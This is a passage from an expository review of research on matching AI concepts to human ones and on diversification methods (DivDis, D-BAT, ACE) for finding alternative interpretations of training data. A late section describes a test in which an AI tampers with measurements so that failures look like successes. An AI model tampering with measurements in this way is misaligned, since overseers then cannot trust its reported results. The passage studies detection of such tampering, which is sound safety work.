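which goes from A's symbol back to the thing it stands for, and from there to B's word. The text can be short because g_A and g_B both exist already. A random string of characters has no g_A to reverse.

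A reader of Armstrong's post pointed out that a short bilingual text leaves out most of the vocabulary. But if the text gives the words for "river" and "boat", B can guess the word for "oar" from the sentences that contain it, and each correct guess makes the next one easier. The reader thought we might be able to decipher a large enough body of writing in Linear A without a bilingual text, because it would describe a world we already know.

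The philosopher W. V. O. Quine was more pessimistic about translation. He imagined a linguist who hears someone say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and pointing at the animal doesn't settle which, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts.

In Armstrong's easier case, where "gavagai" means either a rabbit or a cooked meal, the evidence can build up quickly. Suppose B takes "snark" to mean fur, and expects fur in 95% of scenes with a rabbit and 5% of scenes with a meal. If A's text mentions snark in three separate scenes with gavagai, the odds that "gavagai" means a rabbit rise from even to 19 × 19 × 19, or about 6,900 to 1. Conversely, if B already knew that "gavagai" meant a rabbit, the same scenes would suggest that "snark" meant fur.

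However, both guesses could be wrong. If gavagai meant a hot meal and snark meant steam, the words would occur together just as reliably. B can rule this out by learning one of the words from a bilingual text, or by checking how both words relate to many others. For example, if gavagai can run away, the word is unlikely to mean a hot meal.

Some ambiguities remain no matter how much ordinary text is available. If A has only ever seen white rabbits, "gavagai" could mean "white rabbit", or it could mean "rabbit" while A also believes that all rabbits are white. A would talk and act the same way in both cases until a brown rabbit appeared. Quine's example does not worry Armstrong for a similar reason. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts, so B makes the same predictions whichever way it translates "gavagai".

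### Grounding between two agents

Armstrong then defines grounding without referring to the world's own features, since physics may contain no precise definition of "human being" for a symbol to match. He compares A's symbols with B's instead. B can't look inside A, so B works with an estimate f*_A of A's symbol f_A. Let h_B be everything B has observed. B treats f_A as perfectly grounded if B has some feature f_B of its own such that

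Q_B(f*_A = n | h_B) = Q_B(f_B = n | h_B)

for every value n and every possible history h_B, where Q_B is the probability according to B. In words, B's estimate of A's symbol always equals B's estimate of the corresponding feature.

This requirement is far too strong. Suppose the symbol is the number of people in a room. When A is inside and B is in the corridor, B should trust A's count. When they change places, B would be foolish to trust it, but the definition requires B to believe that A's count is right in both cases. In practice, B keeps track of what A can see, and knows that a lifelike robot in bad light might make A count one person too many. Armstrong concludes that working out what someone else's symbols refer to is a messy empirical matter of judging their knowledge, honesty and accuracy.

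B can also satisfy the definition while being wrong about how A works. Suppose A has no symbol for cold, but feels fear and disgust together whenever it gets cold and at no other time. B might treat "fear plus disgust" as a single feature called "cold" and successfully use it to predict the temperature. B would then regard A's "cold" as well grounded, even though A has no such feature.

That does no harm in conversation, but it could mislead developers who are looking for happiness inside an AI. If A met a rat in its kitchen on a warm day, it might feel fear and disgust, and B would wrongly infer that the kitchen was cold. Similarly, developers might find a variable that matched happiness in every case they checked, then discover that it represents a cheerful face and voice. Armstrong's condition would exclude this variable because the condition covers every possible history, but nobody can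 check them all.

### Do separate networks learn the same concepts?

Matching is easier if different systems learn similar features independently. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks do this even when they learn from different kinds of data. They argued that pictures and sentences record the same world, so networks that get better at modelling either should converge on a shared statistical model of that world.

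A vision model and a language model have different vectors, often of different lengths, so Huh and colleagues compared which items each network treats as similar. They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture they found the k = 10 most similar pictures according to the vision model, and for its caption the 10 most similar captions according to the language model. The score is

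average over i of |N_picture(i) ∩ N_caption(i)| / k

where N(i) is the set of nearest neighbours of item i. If two of the ten neighbours of a lighthouse photograph are also neighbours of its caption, the lighthouse scores 0.2. Unrelated networks would score about 0.01 by chance, and networks that agreed on every neighbour would score 1.

Language models that predicted text better agreed more with vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of visual tasks were more like one another. But the agreement between language and vision models reached only 0.16. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with major differences still to explain.

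They offered several reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also proved a result for an idealised world. A certain kind of network learns vectors whose dot product (a measure of their similarity) matches, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

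which measures how much more often the events a and b occur together than they would by chance. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, these numbers are the same for pictures and text, so both networks learn the same pattern of similarities. This is Armstrong's point about gavagai and fur on a larger scale. It also works fairly well for colours, because the co-occurrence of colours in photographs and of colour words in text yields roughly the same arrangement, and both resemble how people perceive colours.

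Real captions don't match pictures one to one, because a caption leaves out most of what is in its picture and could fit many others. Huh and colleagues acknowledged that their proof doesn't strictly cover such data.

### Translation without a key

Translation without a bilingual text, which the reader thought might work for Linear A, is now possible for some neural networks. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated between embedding models, which turn a whole passage of text into one vector. They gave their program, vec2vec, a million vectors from each of two models, but not the passages themselves. The two sets of vectors came from different passages, so the program had no pairs of vectors for the same text.

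vec2vec learns to map both sets of vectors into a shared space and out again. A second network tries to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, which pushes the translations towards the right overall distribution. A vector that goes to the other model's space and back should return to where it started, and passages that were close together should stay close. Without the round-trip requirement or the requirement to preserve distances, the program's accuracy for one pair of models fell from 91% to zero.

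Jha and colleagues tested the full program on passages similar to those in training. Depending on the pair of models, 82% to 100% of the translated vectors were closer to the correct vector than to any of the other 8,191 in their batch. However, the method needs a large sample. When they cut the sample from one model to 50,000 vectors, accuracy for one pair was still 81%, but with 10,000 it was 1%.

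Accuracy varied much more on medical records. Two pairs of models scored 100%, but their vectors had been similar enough to match on ordinary passages without translation. Two other pairs scored only 1%. For one of these, the average cosine similarity (1 if two vectors point in the same direction) between the translation and the correct vector was 0.82, almost the same as the 0.83 on ordinary passages, where accuracy was 84%. The translations still pointed in roughly the right direction, but probably not precisely enough to distinguish one patient's record from thousands of similar ones.

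This is good evidence that text models share a structure that a program can find. Jha and colleagues recovered some information about diseases that the training passages never mentioned. But all the passages were text, and the models had similar training objectives. Translations into the space of CLIP, a model trained on both pictures and text, matched the right vector at most 35% of the time. Matching an AI's concepts with a person's is harder still, because nobody has a million vectors representing a person's concepts.

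### How fine is the agreement?

The evidence for convergence has since come under close scrutiny, beginning with the measures themselves. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that large networks can look similar for statistical reasons. Longer vectors raise many similarity scores even when the vectors are random. Deeper networks also have more layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and recalculated the score many times. If τ is a threshold that shuffled data rarely exceed, the corrected score is

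max[(s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0]

where s is the original score and 1 is the highest possible. A score of 0.28 with a threshold of 0.20 therefore shrinks to 0.10.

The correction removed most of the trend for measures that compare the whole pattern of similarities. With one such measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), the correlation between a language model's ability and its alignment with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. With the nearest-neighbour measure, it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are becoming more alike in which items are neighbours but not in the distances between them. Whole-pattern measures also call for caution because similar architecture can produce a high score before a network has learned anything. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random, untrained weights had a CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared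 with 0.612 for trained ones.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) then questioned the nearest-neighbour comparison in *Back into Plato's Cave*. In a set of 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest to a photograph of a car may be the only ones with vehicles in them. In a set of millions, a vision model can find cars in the same pose, while a language model finds captions about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues increased the set to 15 million items, agreement between pictures and text on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models or pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Agreement between pictures and text stayed stable only when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the set.

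Vision and language models both group cars together, but they arrange the cars within that group differently. Koepke and colleagues found that longer captions improved agreement between the two kinds of model, but the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words, and agreement stayed well below that between two vision models. They also found that recent language models no longer followed the original trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge.

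In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) recovered that trend with better captions. On detailed descriptions written by people, the correlation between a language model's score on a test of general knowledge and its agreement with a vision model was 0.66, compared with 0.46 on the noisier Wikipedia captions. It was still 0.59 when they shortened the descriptions to a tenth of their length. Agreement didn't correlate significantly with mathematical ability, which makes sense if the shared structure mostly concerns what things are like. But they again used sets of 1,024 pairs, so their result doesn't answer the objection about fine detail.

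Language models show a similar pattern among themselves. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 of them by correlating the distances between sentences in each model. The correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences but only about 0.10 over the closest ones. This doesn't contradict Gröger and colleagues, who asked whether agreement rises with ability, not how it varies with distance. The models still agreed on some fine distinctions, since agreement was as high among paraphrases of one sentence as among unrelated sentences. Of the changes in meaning that Wu and Khosla tested, changes in logical scope, such as from "not everyone was hurt" to "everyone was unhurt", reduced agreement the most.

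Some of the agreement may also come from which words people use together. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three of the four models reliably grouped words on related topics, but only one reliably grouped synonyms with dissimilar spellings.

The coarse agreement is encouraging for Armstrong's first step. A capable AI will very probably have features that separate people from furniture and cheerful scenes from sad ones, and developers can probably find them. However, value learning depends on the difference between being happy and looking happy, which occur in similar scenes and similar sentences. An AI may well represent this difference, but the experiments give little reason to expect its representation to match ours closely enough for a simple translation to find it.

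### Natural abstractions

A theory of which concepts different minds must share would help match one system's concepts with another's. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with John Wentworth, a wide variety of minds in the same environment will come to use roughly the same high-level concepts, because the environment makes some summaries much more useful than others. He gave trees as an example of a concept that an alien could recognise. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives exact conditions under which one agent's concept must be translatable into another's, though it doesn't prove the hypothesis.

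Imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains them with a latent variable, Λ_A for Alice and Λ_B for Bob. A latent is natural if it meets two conditions. Mediation requires it to account for everything the two parts have in common:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

Once somebody knows Λ, observing X₁ tells them nothing more about X₂. Redundancy requires that either part alone be enough to work out Λ:

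H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0

where H is the uncertainty that remains.

The temperature of a gas in a sealed container comes close to meeting both conditions. It can be measured from any reasonably large portion of the gas, so it is redundant. Once the temperature is known, the exact motions of the molecules in one portion are almost no help in predicting those in a distant portion, so the temperature mediates. The bias of a die is similar. Either half of 1,000 rolls gives a good estimate of the bias, and once the bias is known, the first 500 rolls don't help predict the rest.

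The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that Alice's latent Λ_A and Bob's latent Λ_B each mediate between X₁ and X₂. Alice can then guarantee that Λ_A is a function of Λ_B, whatever latent Bob chooses, if and only if Λ_A is natural.

To prove this, suppose Alice's latent is natural. Both parts of the world contain its information, and Bob's latent must account for everything they share, so Bob's latent contains that information too. For the converse, Bob could choose X₁ as his latent, since someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by being told X₁ again. If Alice's latent is a function of anything Bob might choose, it must therefore be a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, of X₂, which is the redundancy condition.

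When the conditions hold only approximately, the guarantee still holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell give an example in which Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes whether the median result is heads or tails, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two medians usually agree, but not always when the coin is nearly fair. On average, someone who has seen the second batch still has about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median (a bit is the uncertainty of one fair coin flip). Anyone who knows the coin's bias therefore has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's median.

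This also suggests when a concept will not splinter. If an old theory predicts two parts of the world correctly and a new theory explains everything they have in common, any natural latent over them carries over to the new theory. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this to check whether their concepts are likely to survive a future theory.

The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that it is easy to find. If Bob uses X₁ as his latent, Alice's concept is a function of it only in the sense that temperature is a function of the positions and speeds of all the molecules. An AI that stored raw data would satisfy the theorem without having anything that developers could recognise as temperature. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited capacity to use natural latents because these latents are compact, but this is an intuition they don't prove. They also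 note that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

Happiness fits the conditions badly. Let X₁ be how a woman behaves at work and X₂ how she behaves at home. Redundancy requires that either one be enough to tell whether she is happy, but she may hide her misery from her colleagues. Mediation requires that, once we know how happy she is, her behaviour at work reveal nothing more about her behaviour at home, but her health, temperament and native language affect both. Her native language would do better than happiness on redundancy, because a few sentences in either place reveal it. Happiness might still be part of a larger natural latent, or be roughly natural over some other division of the evidence. Nobody has shown either, and the theorem gives no method for finding such a division.

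### What agreement would leave open

Even perfect agreement between networks would not show what their features refer to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises this as the disjunction problem from the philosophy of mind. If a state responds both to happy people and to convincing actors, it could mean "happy" and sometimes be wrong, or it could mean "happy or acting happy" and never be wrong. Similarity measures can't settle which it means, because a hundred networks with the same state would agree with one another under either interpretation. The same problem arises within a single network when a feature could mean "cat" or "black", or "happy people" or "videos of happy people".

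Truth is another example. According to *The Indra Representation Hypothesis for Multimodal Alignment* (2026), Bürger and colleagues found that language models of different sizes and from different families represent truth in a similar two-dimensional form. This is encouraging for anyone who wants honest answers from an AI, but the shared feature could track what people would accept as true rather than what is true, as with the human simulator in ELK.

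Matching moral concepts raises further problems. Huh and colleagues asked how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is easy to write in English. They suggested that two networks' representations can match only as far as their data contain the same information, so pictures can't confirm what a language model has learned about rights. Language models' concepts for such words will probably still match one another, because the models learn from much of the same text. But that text contains people's disagreements. Two models could have identical features for how people use the word "fair", including who applies it to equal shares and who applies it to rewards for effort, without anything in either model favoring one use over the other.

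The pressures towards convergence also come from situations that occur in the data. Networks learn similar features for happiness because happy people smile, have friends and say that they are happy, and a network that misses this predicts badly. Cases that hardly ever occur, such as a person who can no longer form memories but feels content at every moment, create no such pressure. Two networks that classify everyone else the same way could classify this person differently and still predict equally well. If they classified this person the same way, it might only be because both had extended the concept in the same way, and people might have extended it differently.

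## How can a program find several interpretations of the same training data?

Armstrong's argument depends on a search that returns several candidate goals, including both R1 (making people happy) and R2 (making videos of happy people). Ordinary training returns a single network, which gives one answer for each new case and doesn't show when another network with the same training score would have answered differently. Since about 2021, researchers have been building programs that learn several interpretations at once, an approach they call diversification. They have mostly tested it on sorting pictures and short texts. These tasks are far simpler than learning what people value, but their answers are easy to check.

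Suppose every training image contains two handwritten digits, one above the other. Two 0s are labelled "0", and two 1s are labelled "1". A person sees two possible rules, reading the top digit or reading the bottom one, but a program could find hundreds in the pixels. In MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, each digit is a grid of 28 × 28 pixels. A 0 usually has a hole in the middle and a 1 usually has ink there, so the central pixel of either digit is almost enough to predict the label.

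The program is then given some images without labels, including a few with a 0 above a 1 or a 1 above a 0. On these mixed images, a rule based on the top digit and a rule based on the bottom digit give opposite answers. A rule based on the central pixel of the top digit still nearly always agrees with the rule based on the whole top digit, so the program doesn't need to choose between those two yet. The unlabelled images therefore reduce hundreds of rules to a few groups that give different answers from each other. The program has to find one rule from each group without being told which digits are in which image.

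### Why ordinary training finds only one rule

Neural networks have a simplicity bias, meaning that they tend to learn the simplest rule that fits their training data and ignore more complicated rules that fit equally well. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) measures the simplicity of a feature by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the classes with it. The bias may be one reason networks work well on new data, since the simple rule is often the right one. But it does harm when the simplest rule depends on an accident of how people collected the data. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) mentions a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin drain in place to treat it. A classifier could learn to look for the drain, and then do worse on untreated patients.

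Teney and colleagues demonstrated the bias with images made of four blocks: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a small photograph. In training, any one of the four blocks was enough to work out the label. They then tested the networks on images in which only one block still matched the label. Networks trained in the ordinary way used only the handwritten digit. When the matching block was one of the other three, they did no better than the 50% expected by chance.

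An ensemble, which is a set of networks trained separately from different random starting points, doesn't provide several interpretations if all the networks have the same bias. Teney and colleagues trained 32 networks at a time and repeated the experiment five times, and every network relied on the handwritten digit alone.

An ensemble can also fail when several features are about equally simple, like the top and bottom digits. In a small test with three features, Lee and colleagues found that separately trained networks each used a roughly equal mix of all three. Such an ensemble might give an uncertain prediction for a 0 above a 1, which is a useful warning. But it would contain no classifier that used only the top digit, so nobody could select that rule.

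### DivDis

DivDis, a program by Lee and colleagues, first learns several classifiers that fit the training labels but classify unlabelled images differently. It then uses a few more labels to choose between them.

The classifiers share most of a single network, which turns each image into a list of features. Several small output units, called heads, each use this list to give their own answer. At every training step the program takes a batch of labelled images and a batch of unlabelled ones, and adjusts the network to reduce

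Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} I(fᵢ; fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ D(pᵢ ‖ p)

Here fᵢ is head i, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights the developers choose. L(fᵢ) is the usual penalty for getting labelled images wrong, so every head has to fit the training data. I(fᵢ; fⱼ) is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled images, which measures how much one head's answers reveal about the other's. D(pᵢ ‖ p) compares the mix of answers that head i gives on the unlabelled images with the mix the developers expect, usually the one in the training labels.

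For example, suppose there are 100 unlabelled images, 25 with each combination of digits, and the first head classifies them by the top digit.

| What the second head does on the unlabelled images | Images on which the heads agree | Mutual information | Last term for the second head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the top digit too | 100 | 1 bit | 0 |
| Gives the opposite of the first head's answer | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |
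| Answers "0" every time | 50 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Reads the bottom digit | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Rewarding disagreement alone would favour a second head that always gives the opposite answer to the first, even though both rely on the same digit. Mutual information is as high in that case as if the heads always agreed, because each head's answers can be predicted from the other's. The last term rules out a head that ignores the image. Only a head that uses the bottom digit avoids both penalties.

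In the second stage, the program ranks the unlabelled images by how strongly the heads disagree, and a person labels the top few. In the digit example, these would be clear cases of a 0 above a 1 or the reverse. If the person labels a 0 above a 1 as "0", the program selects the head that reads the top digit. Labelling random images would be less useful because the heads would agree on many of them. Another method needs no new labels. Software can highlight the part of a training image that each head relies on, and a person who knows which part matters can choose the head that uses it.

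Lee and colleagues tested a version of the double-digit task in which each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph. The task was to classify the photograph, but in training 0 always appeared with a car and 1 with a truck. DivDis classified more than 75% of new images correctly and needed one label to identify the better head, while earlier methods did no better than chance.

Lee and colleagues also used Waterbirds, a set of pictures of water birds and land birds placed against water or land backgrounds. Their version of the training set had no land birds on water and no water birds on land, so the background predicted every label. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the classifier handles worst. DivDis scored 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ensemble of two networks. Using extra labels to pick the better member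 of the ensemble raised its score to only 36.0%. Extra labels help little when none of the available classifiers is good, so the improvement came from learning different classifiers.

DivDis's results were less impressive on photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise hair colour and the misleading feature was gender. Its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%. A rival method reached 81.1% when its developers could tune it using group labels, but only 40.6% when they couldn't.

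Lee and colleagues also gave DivDis 20 heads on a simple task with points on a plane, where either coordinate was enough to predict the label. The heads spread over the whole range of straight lines that fitted the data, including the diagonal that weights both coordinates equally. This is good coverage, but most of those lines, like the stranger weighted sums in Armstrong's rube factory, fit the labels without matching any rule a person would have in mind.

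### Comparing gradients and training for disagreement

Teney and colleagues' method came a year before DivDis and doesn't need unlabelled images. It compares the classifiers' gradients, which show how much a classifier's answer would change if each feature of the input changed slightly. Besides the usual penalty for wrong answers, every pair of classifiers g₁ and g₂ receives a penalty of

∇g₁(h) · ∇g₂(h)

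at each training image, where h is the list of features that the network has extracted from the image. Suppose that there are only two features, one for each digit. A classifier that reads only the top digit has a gradient of (1, 0), and one that reads only the bottom digit has a gradient of (0, 1). The product of these two is 0, while two classifiers that both read the top digit have a product of 1. The penalty therefore pushes the classifiers to rely on different features, and with its help the collection learned patterns in the four-block images that ordinary training had ignored.

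The drawback is that a huge number of features differ from one another, and the training images don't show which differences will matter later. Lee and colleagues tried their own version of this method, with two classifiers, on their Waterbirds images, and it scored 33.4%, no better than the ordinary ensemble. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues pointed out in *Agree to Disagree* (2022) that the method can also miss a feature if the shared part of the network has already discarded it.

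Pagliardini and colleagues' own program, D-BAT, does use unlabelled images, and it trains its classifiers one after another. The first learns in the ordinary way and so probably picks up the simplest rule. The second has to fit the same labels but disagree with the first on the unlabelled images. For each of these images it receives a penalty of

−log [p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0)]

where p₁(0) is the probability that the first classifier gives to the answer "0", and so on. The expression in brackets is the probability that the two answers differ. If both classifiers are 90% sure of "0", it comes to 0.18 and the penalty (with natural logarithms) is 1.71. If the second classifier is 90% sure of "1" instead, the penalty falls to 0.20.

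Pagliardini and colleagues proved that their method, D-BAT, works in an idealised case. Suppose that colour and shape both predict the label perfectly in training, the first classifier has learned colour, and the unlabelled data consist of the combinations that training left out. The best second classifier then uses shape and ignores colour. They also tested D-BAT on handwritten digits in which each digit had its own colour. When they coloured the digits at random, accuracy was 12.3% with ordinary training, barely above the 10% expected by chance, and 90.2% with D-BAT.

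On the task with digits and photographs, D-BAT's accuracy depended heavily on the choice of unlabelled images. It was 73.3% when they showed cars and trucks, but 58.0% when they showed frogs, cats and other things. Pagliardini and colleagues also warned that if the second classifier can easily tell which images are unlabelled, it may follow the first classifier's rule on the training images and reverse it on the others. It would then satisfy both requirements without learning anything new.

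### The happy faces benchmark

*Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, from Armstrong's company Aligned AI, applies the same idea to happiness. Its images show faces with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across them. In the labelled images, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" and every face that isn't smiling has the word "SAD". An ordinary network would probably learn to read the word, because it is more prominent than the expression. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the developers wanted the network to recognise emotions or read text.

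The unlabelled images contain all four combinations of face and word, with no indication of which combination each image contains. A program has to use these and the labelled images to produce one classifier for expressions and another for words. Aligned AI then tests both classifiers on equal numbers of the four combinations.

The mix rate is the proportion of unlabelled images in which the face and the word conflict, and the task gets harder as it falls. A low mix rate is also more realistic, since a system in use may come across very few conflicting cases before it has to act. Aligned AI's eventual aim is to notice the ambiguity from a single image. The benchmark has two scores: the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers are right more than 90% of the time, and the average performance at mix rates from 0% to 30%, where a perfect program would score 1. These averages look more impressive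 than they are, because a program whose two classifiers both read the word would still average 0.75 by getting every word and half the expressions right.

When Aligned AI released the benchmark, the best results were a performance of 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and an average of 0.903. Aligned AI had compared DivDis, which works best at a mix rate of about 50%, with its own method, which was then unpublished.

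One reader saw this as a problem of clustering, or sorting unlabelled data into groups of similar items. A program could sort the unlabelled images into four clusters and use the labelled images to identify the smiling "HAPPY" faces and the unsmiling "SAD" ones. The two ways to assign the remaining clusters would then give the two classifiers. This helps show what the task requires, but it only works if the four combinations are the most obvious clusters. A program might just as easily sort the photographs by lighting or by the person's age.

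### What later tests found

By the end of 2022 it was clear that diversification could recover a rule that ordinary training missed, but less clear whether it could do so outside favourable conditions. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that DivDis and D-BAT depended heavily on such conditions. In their tests, the researchers assumed that someone always chose the best classifier a program had produced, which favoured both methods.

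The performance of DivDis and D-BAT depended on how often the two features conflicted in the unlabelled images. DivDis did best when they conflicted in half of the images, and D-BAT when they conflicted in all of them. At other proportions, accuracy on the task with digits and photographs fell by as much as 30 percentage points. Adjusting the strength of the penalty or adding classifiers didn't make up for the loss.

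The double-digit example shows why DivDis has this problem. With a mix rate of 10%, the top and bottom digits match in 90% of unlabelled images. A head that reads the top digit and one that reads the bottom digit therefore have mutual information of about 0.53 bits. These are the heads the developers want, but DivDis penalises them for agreeing on images where both are right. It can reduce the penalty by making one of them give wrong answers.

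Benoit and colleagues then varied the network and its pretraining, the earlier training that teaches it general-purpose features. The second-best choice scored up to 20 points lower than the best on Waterbirds and on a set of pictures of household and office objects. No choice was best on both, and a network's score on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, poorly predicted its score on these datasets.

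They also found that adding more classifiers didn't help. With the second-best network for each program, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds stayed at 57.1% as the number of classifiers rose from two to five. For DivDis it fell from 49.4% to 48.4%, and accuracy also fell with larger numbers, up to 64. This is discouraging for Armstrong's argument, because one might hope that 50 candidates would include the intended goal when two don't.

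Another obstacle to using many candidates is the amount of computation required. In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, including Teney (2024), criticised training models to disagree on separate out-of-distribution samples for this reason.

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) responds most directly to the problem with mix rates. ACE stands for "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation", and Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues had already used it in *CoinRun* (2023) for an agent that plays a video game. The 2025 version trains its heads to disagree only on the images where they already disagree most. Developers give it a lower bound on the mix rate. If the bound is 10% and there are 100 unlabelled images, ACE picks the five images that look most like cases where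 the first head should answer "0" and the second "1", and the five that look most like the reverse. It trains the heads to give those answers with more confidence and does not train them to disagree on the other 90. It then chooses again, so a slight difference between the heads can gradually become a clear one.

If the true mix rate is at least as high as the bound, ACE does not penalize the correct pair of heads. If the bound is too high, ACE wrongly trains the heads to disagree on some images in which the digits match. With a bound of 50% and a true mix rate of 10%, it has to select at least 40 such images.

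Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on six tasks. Five used images or simple points. In the sixth, the program had to decide whether one sentence contradicted another. In training, every contradiction contained a negation word such as "not", and no other example did. Averaged over the six tasks, ACE with a bound of 10% did best when the true mix rate was 10%. With a bound of 50%, it did best at mix rates of 50% or more and badly at lower rates.

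They also tested the programs on the original Waterbirds, whose training set contains some birds on the "wrong" background. The figures are percentages.

| Method | Bird, average accuracy | Background, average accuracy | Bird, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 |
| ACE, bound of 10% | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 |
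| ACE, bound of 50% | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 |

With the better bound, ACE was only slightly better than DivDis at recognising birds, but much better at separating the background as a second concept. With the worse bound, it was barely better than ordinary training on the hardest group. Developers who don't know the mix rate therefore need a way to estimate it. Daniels and colleagues suggest trying many bounds and looking for the point where ACE can no longer satisfy its penalty. This gave a strong signal on artificial images and a moderate one on real photographs, but they chose the cut-off using the correct answers, which developers would not have.

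These comparisons are not independent, since Armstrong and his Aligned AI colleague Rebecca Gorman are among the co-authors and the company paid for part of the work. D-BAT did poorly, but it might do better with a different setting. Pagliardini and colleagues had reported 88.7% for it on Waterbirds, and Daniels and colleagues gave the disagreement penalty much more weight than its designers had found effective. They did this because they didn't allow any method to use labels from the new data for tuning.

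The test of ACE most relevant to alignment resembles the diamond in the vault. A model predicts measurements of what an AI has done, and in some cases the AI has tampered with the measurements to hide a bad result. The program has to distinguish real successes from fake ones, using labelled examples without tampering and unlabelled examples where tampering is possible. On the diamond task, ACE came within one percentage point of the best existing method, which looks for cases where several measurements contradict one another. ACE doesn't need such contradictions, so it might still work against an AI that can alter every measurement consistently. On a second task, which used stories, ACE did better than the simple baselines but not as well as the best method.

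In this test, nobody had to choose between the two heads, because the AI's tampering only made failures look like successes. When the heads disagreed, the one that output "failure" was therefore correct. Knowing the direction of the tampering was very useful, but people supplied that knowledge.

### Who decides which features matter?

In all these experiments, people knew the two features in advance. They built data in which the features did not always occur together, asked for two classifiers, and judged the results by their own definitions of the features. An obvious objection is that people had already done the difficult part. A reader of Aligned AI's post asked what would stop a contestant from cropping the images so that one classifier saw only the face and the other only the word. The reply was that this would be cheating, because it would use a person's knowledge of the features.

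Armstrong answers the general objection by arguing that the unlabelled data determine which features matter, so nobody has to list the possible interpretations in advance. Aligned AI contrasts this with a Bayesian approach, which would need a prior that already included "expression" and "word" as possible targets. A diversification program separates them only after processing images in which they conflict. In the double-digit example, nobody tells the program that there are two digits. If the unlabelled images had varied the colour of the ink instead of mixing the digits, nothing would have led the same program to separate the top digit from the bottom one.

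This is a good answer to the question of which differences are worth noticing. It is less convincing about which interpretations the program will find, because a result by Benoit and colleagues shows how little disagreement alone achieves. Suppose there are four unlabelled images and the correct label for each is 0. Consider seven classifiers that label them

1111, 0011, 1100, 0101, 1010, 0110 and 1001

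Every pair of these classifiers agrees on at most two of the four images, so the collection is very diverse, but none of them gets more than two images right. Benoit and colleagues proved that for n images there can be 2n − 1 such classifiers, none better than guessing. A large neural network can represent any of these labellings and still fit the training data.

In practice the programs do much better than this, because networks learn some rules more easily than others. The simplicity bias that causes the original problem therefore also helps solve it. But this means that the interpretations a program finds depend partly on the network. Benoit and colleagues showed this with D-BAT by keeping the training data fixed and changing the unlabelled images and the type of network. With one set of unlabelled images, a simple network got 89.2% right and a more elaborate one 56.7%. With another set,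 the simple network got 55.4% and the elaborate one 77.0%.

ACE relies on a more specific assumption about which rules people care about, namely that human concepts have gaps between them. It therefore tries to place the boundaries between classes where there are few examples. Daniels and colleagues justify this with the natural abstraction hypothesis. The assumption suits digits, since few shapes are halfway between a 0 and a 1, but it suits happiness less well because people can be happy to any degree. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that even where the assumption holds, heads may differ on an unrelated feature while still fitting the labels.

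People also influence the outcome when they collect the unlabelled data, as D-BAT's results with cars and frogs showed. They choose the number of heads and, for ACE, the lower bound and whether to expect both kinds of conflict equally often. That last choice can matter a great deal. In the celebrity photographs, for example, one kind of conflict between hair colour and gender was 49 times as common as the other. These human choices are not a serious objection to using the programs as engineering tools. Aligned AI described its benchmark as a model of a tool that would help engineers who already knew their subject, by alerting them when features that occurred together in training no longer did so in use.

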